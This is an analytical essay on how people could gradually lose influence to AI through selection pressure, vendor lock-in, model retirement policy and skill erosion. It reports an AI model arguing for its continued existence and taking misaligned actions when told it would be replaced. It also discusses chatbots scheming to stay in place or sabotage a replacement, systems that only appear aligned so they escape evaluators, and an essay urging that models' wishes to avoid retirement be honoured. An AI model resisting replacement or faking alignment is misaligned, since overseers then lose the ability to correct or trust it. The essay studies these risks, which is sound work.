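An office stuck with a second-rate chatbot sends out worse letters than it could, but the harm is limited. The harm could be more serious if AI became hard to remove across a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems.

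### Losing influence that nobody set out to take

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because institutions need people's work. Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Even a destructive ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

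If AI systems did most of this work, institutions could do well while serving people badly. Firms and ministries would replace people wherever AI was cheaper or better, and any that held back would lose out to the rest. Using one institution to repair another might only move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

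Some of the historical evidence comes from states funded mainly by oil, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need little tax from them. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, so a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can still respond to their wishes.

In 2026, Brendan Kelters made a related claim about selection, which he calls *Systematic Alignment Decay*. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* summarises it. He argues that selection keeps one group treating another well only if the two are related, or if the second group can reward good treatment or extort it. AI systems are not related to us, and as they take over more roles, people lose the power to reward or threaten them, so the systems' good conduct towards people gradually disappears. On this view, aligning each system before release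 doesn't solve the problem, because selection continues afterwards.

The doubtful step in Kelters's argument is that people lose power as AI spreads. A hospital that runs a thousand AI systems and can cancel any of them may be more powerful than it was before. The argument begins to apply when AI systems also influence which AI systems people cancel, renew or copy.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a more conditional result with a mathematical model. AI systems of the same line share weights and data centres, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. Some copies are aligned, meaning that they spend part of their resources on helping people, and the rest are self-directed. After a failure, people restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Let p be the chance of a failure in each generation,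 c the share of its growth that an aligned copy gives up, and h the line's own capacity to restore its copies, relative to people's. If s is above 1/2 and people offer no other rewards, the line grows fastest in the long run when its aligned share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the formula gives:

| s | h | Aligned share that selection favours |
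|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0% |

So selection can favour helping people, but only while people can tell which systems helped them and those systems still need human help. This supports the direction of Kelters's argument but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred, people came out ahead within ten human generations 52% of the time. Nobody has good estimates of p or h for real systems, and Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

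### Three objections

People may notice what is happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out organised opposition. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a determined institution can stop using an AI system it has already adopted.

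This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which nobody resists, and it should make us think such scenarios are less likely. But the Pentagon turned away from only one supplier and did not give up AI. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a country that resisted by giving up AI's economic benefits might keep its citizens' influence but fall behind its rivals. Jedlička's view isn't very reassuring either, because he expects major social conflict and lists attachment and lock-in among the forces at work.

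People can also choose badly. Lo and Zhao consider evaluators who penalise self-directed systems but misjudge 10% of cases. In their example, genuinely aligned systems do best only if the penalty cuts a system's growth by about 12% to 56%. If the penalty is smaller, self-directed systems grow faster despite it. If it is larger, systems that only appear aligned do best, because they avoid the penalties that aligned systems sometimes receive by mistake.

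Another objection is that vendors compete. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models that businesses buy. A later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reports that the price of a given level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. These findings are good evidence against permanent lock-in to one model. However, the earlier version also found that most firms mostly use a single model.

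Consumers show a similar pattern. Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. The survey doesn't show how many people stay with an assistant out of habit and how many stay because they like it best.

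Competition does even less to reduce dependence on AI in general. Ten companies could compete for every contract while the share of work that people can still do falls each year. This matters because several effects described earlier, such as models' preference for model-written text, favour AI as a whole more than any one product.

The third objection is that depending on something useful need not be harmful. Most people couldn't manage without electricity, but few would say that this dependence harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that deferring to an AI is not disempowering in itself, but can become so if it distorts what people believe or leads them to value judgments that aren't really theirs. Letting a chatbot decide whether to leave a marriage might therefore leave someone worse off in a way that following a navigation app does not.

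Dependence may also harm people other than the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an assistant helped one person while a bystander shared the same space. The bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings when the assistant inferred its user's goal and pursued it, and in 27% when it tried to increase the user's own power to act. The settings are artificial, but they show why we can't judge dependence only by asking whether users are satisfied.

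The objections make the worst outcome seem less likely, but they don't rule it out. Ordinary lock-in and some loss of skill are already happening. The claim that failing institutions would weaken each other until nobody could reverse the process still rests on theory and historical analogy.

### Why the diagnosis matters

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that competition among many systems and optimisation by a single system can each lead to the same outcome, where people keep formal authority but lose real influence. It concludes that we should worry about this outcome rather than any particular route to it. That is reasonable for judging how bad the outcome would be, but the choice of remedy depends on the route.

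Suppose the housing office concludes that its chatbot is scheming to stay, and has the developer retrain it. This may solve the problem if the chatbot really was scheming. But if the entrenchment was unplanned, the forms, saved prompts and contract will still favour the retrained chatbot or anything similar. In the two-variant model, a more innocent replacement for A that can use the same resource would keep A's advantage of 0.2.

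Wrongly assuming that a chatbot has no aims could be worse than the opposite mistake. An office that assumes this might announce a replacement six months ahead and have the chatbot move its own records. A chatbot that was trying to stay in place would then have six months and plenty of access to work against the replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when fictional tests told it that it would be replaced. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the test left it no other option. Until an office knows whether its chatbot is trying to stay in place, it should have something else handle the move.

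### Making a system easier to leave

Rehearsing a switch to another system would keep past use from making the current one harder to replace. The housing office could write its letters with a rival's chatbot for one week a year to find out which forms only the incumbent can fill in. In the earlier example of a reorganised office, the incumbent wrote 80 usable letters out of 100 and the rival wrote 72. At those rates, a week with the rival would reduce the year's usable letters by about 0.2%. The office would also have to pay for a second contract and spend time setting up the rival's chatbot.

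Nobody seems to have published results from regular rehearsals of this kind. The nearest common practice is testing before a forced change. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises developers to test newer models well before the old one retires, and shows them how to find where they still use it. But every replacement it recommends is another Anthropic model, so these tests make it easier to switch models without making it easier to switch suppliers.

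*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a right to move one's history to another AI would make it easier to change suppliers. AI agents may also do much of the work of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that lock-in based only on this work will disappear, and that lock-in will last only where companies won't let customers export records or where other people refuse to switch.

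Portability also has drawbacks. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) lists the effort of exporting data, the price of running a model over it, and the need to send it to another cloud provider, but considers these barriers temporary. In the model in *Beyond Provenance* (2026), portability gives more people access to memories now but shrinks the stock of memories in the long run. Useful memories need constant updating by both the person and the platform, and one plausible reason for the decline is that a company will invest less in records its rivals can use. All this is still mostly argument and modelling, but a field trial could compare how many customers switch with and without a working export button.

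### Cutting the route to the next model

Labelling and filtering training data would stop one model's output from shaping its successors. According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies now usually modify their public models to keep anything like Bing's Sydney from emerging. But this doesn't remove Sydney's conversations from the web, so each new model may need the same changes.

Filtering by content can miss traits that pass between models. A fondness for owls, for example, passed between copies of the same base model through lists of numbers alone. Labels recording which model wrote each text would be more useful, because a developer could then leave out text from its own model family. But someone has to apply the labels, people can strip them off, and the developer would lose good text along with the bad.

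A company could also replace return visits as the training signal with blind comparisons, paying people who have never used the product to judge its replies against a rival's. Their ratings would not reflect some real benefits, such as a chatbot's knowledge of a tenant's earlier complaints. Context swapping has a similar purpose, but it has worked only in very small tasks.

The larger cost is commercial, because a company that ignored engagement would lose gains like those from Meta's chatbot characters to its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Changing the signal also doesn't affect customers' own choices, so an office could still renew a contract just to avoid rewriting its prompts.

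### Retirement policies

Companies have made the most progress on publishing rules for retiring models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. Sixty days is enough to swap one model for another in a simple program, but the Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude.

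When Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of released models, it also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expressed about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a guidance page for those users.

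Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, notes that retired models are almost never deleted, and that some keep running behind the scenes after they leave an app. Storing a model's weights makes its retirement reversible, which may make it easier for a company to retire it, but does nothing about the habits and forms the model leaves behind. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the welfare of digital minds, likewise calls the promise to preserve weights a good precedent but describes its direct benefit as doubtful.

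Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, on 5 January 2026, and it is still available. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose it and developers can request access. Anthropic picked it partly because many users loved it, and made no such promise for other models. This is kind to those users and has little downside for one model. As a general rule, however, it would select for attachment, because the models people find hardest to give up would stay available longest.

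Setting a retirement date before anyone grows attached to a model would avoid this. Anthropic publishes dates in advance, but they are the earliest dates on which a model might be retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have been retired from 15 October 2026 but was still active in early December. An earliest date protects customers from losing a model suddenly. To limit entrenchment, a developer would need to set a latest date and allow exceptions only for reasons other than popularity.

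Some people object to retirement itself. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that ignoring this harms both the models and their alignment. Newer models object less, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation. If models do have interests, regular retirement does harm that offices and developers have not been considering. But we'd also expect a model to say it wants to continue if it were role-playing or seeking power, so a policy of granting such wishes would need better evidence about what causes them.

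### Keeping people able to do the work

The remaining link is that using AI can erode the skills needed to work without it. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had introduced it. Clinics could schedule some sessions without AI to keep doctors in practice, but those sessions would miss any growths that only the AI would have caught. It is unclear how much practice would be enough.

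Lo and Zhao's model suggests that people won't keep up enough practice on their own. It assumes that independent skills are a burden in normal times, but that only people who have them get through an AI failure. The share of people who stay independent settles at the chance of a failure divided by the size of that burden. If the burden is 30% and the chance of a failure is 6% per generation, 20% of people keep their skills. If AI improves and the chance falls to 3%, only 10% do. More reliable systems would therefore leave fewer people able to check them or take over. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning a skill as soon as they expect AI to master it, well before it does.

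An employer or regulator could require more practice than individuals would choose, as airlines do by making pilots train for emergencies that most will never face. Kelters would go much further and curtail AI itself. He reasons that nobody can know how much AI is too much, so the safe rule is "the less AI the better". That rule would cut every link at once, but also give up the diagnoses and cheaper services that AI makes possible. Uncertainty about a limit also doesn't show that we are near it. Kulveit and colleagues regard most restrictions on AI as stopgaps, and propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A government could use such measures to restrict AI only where people were losing control.
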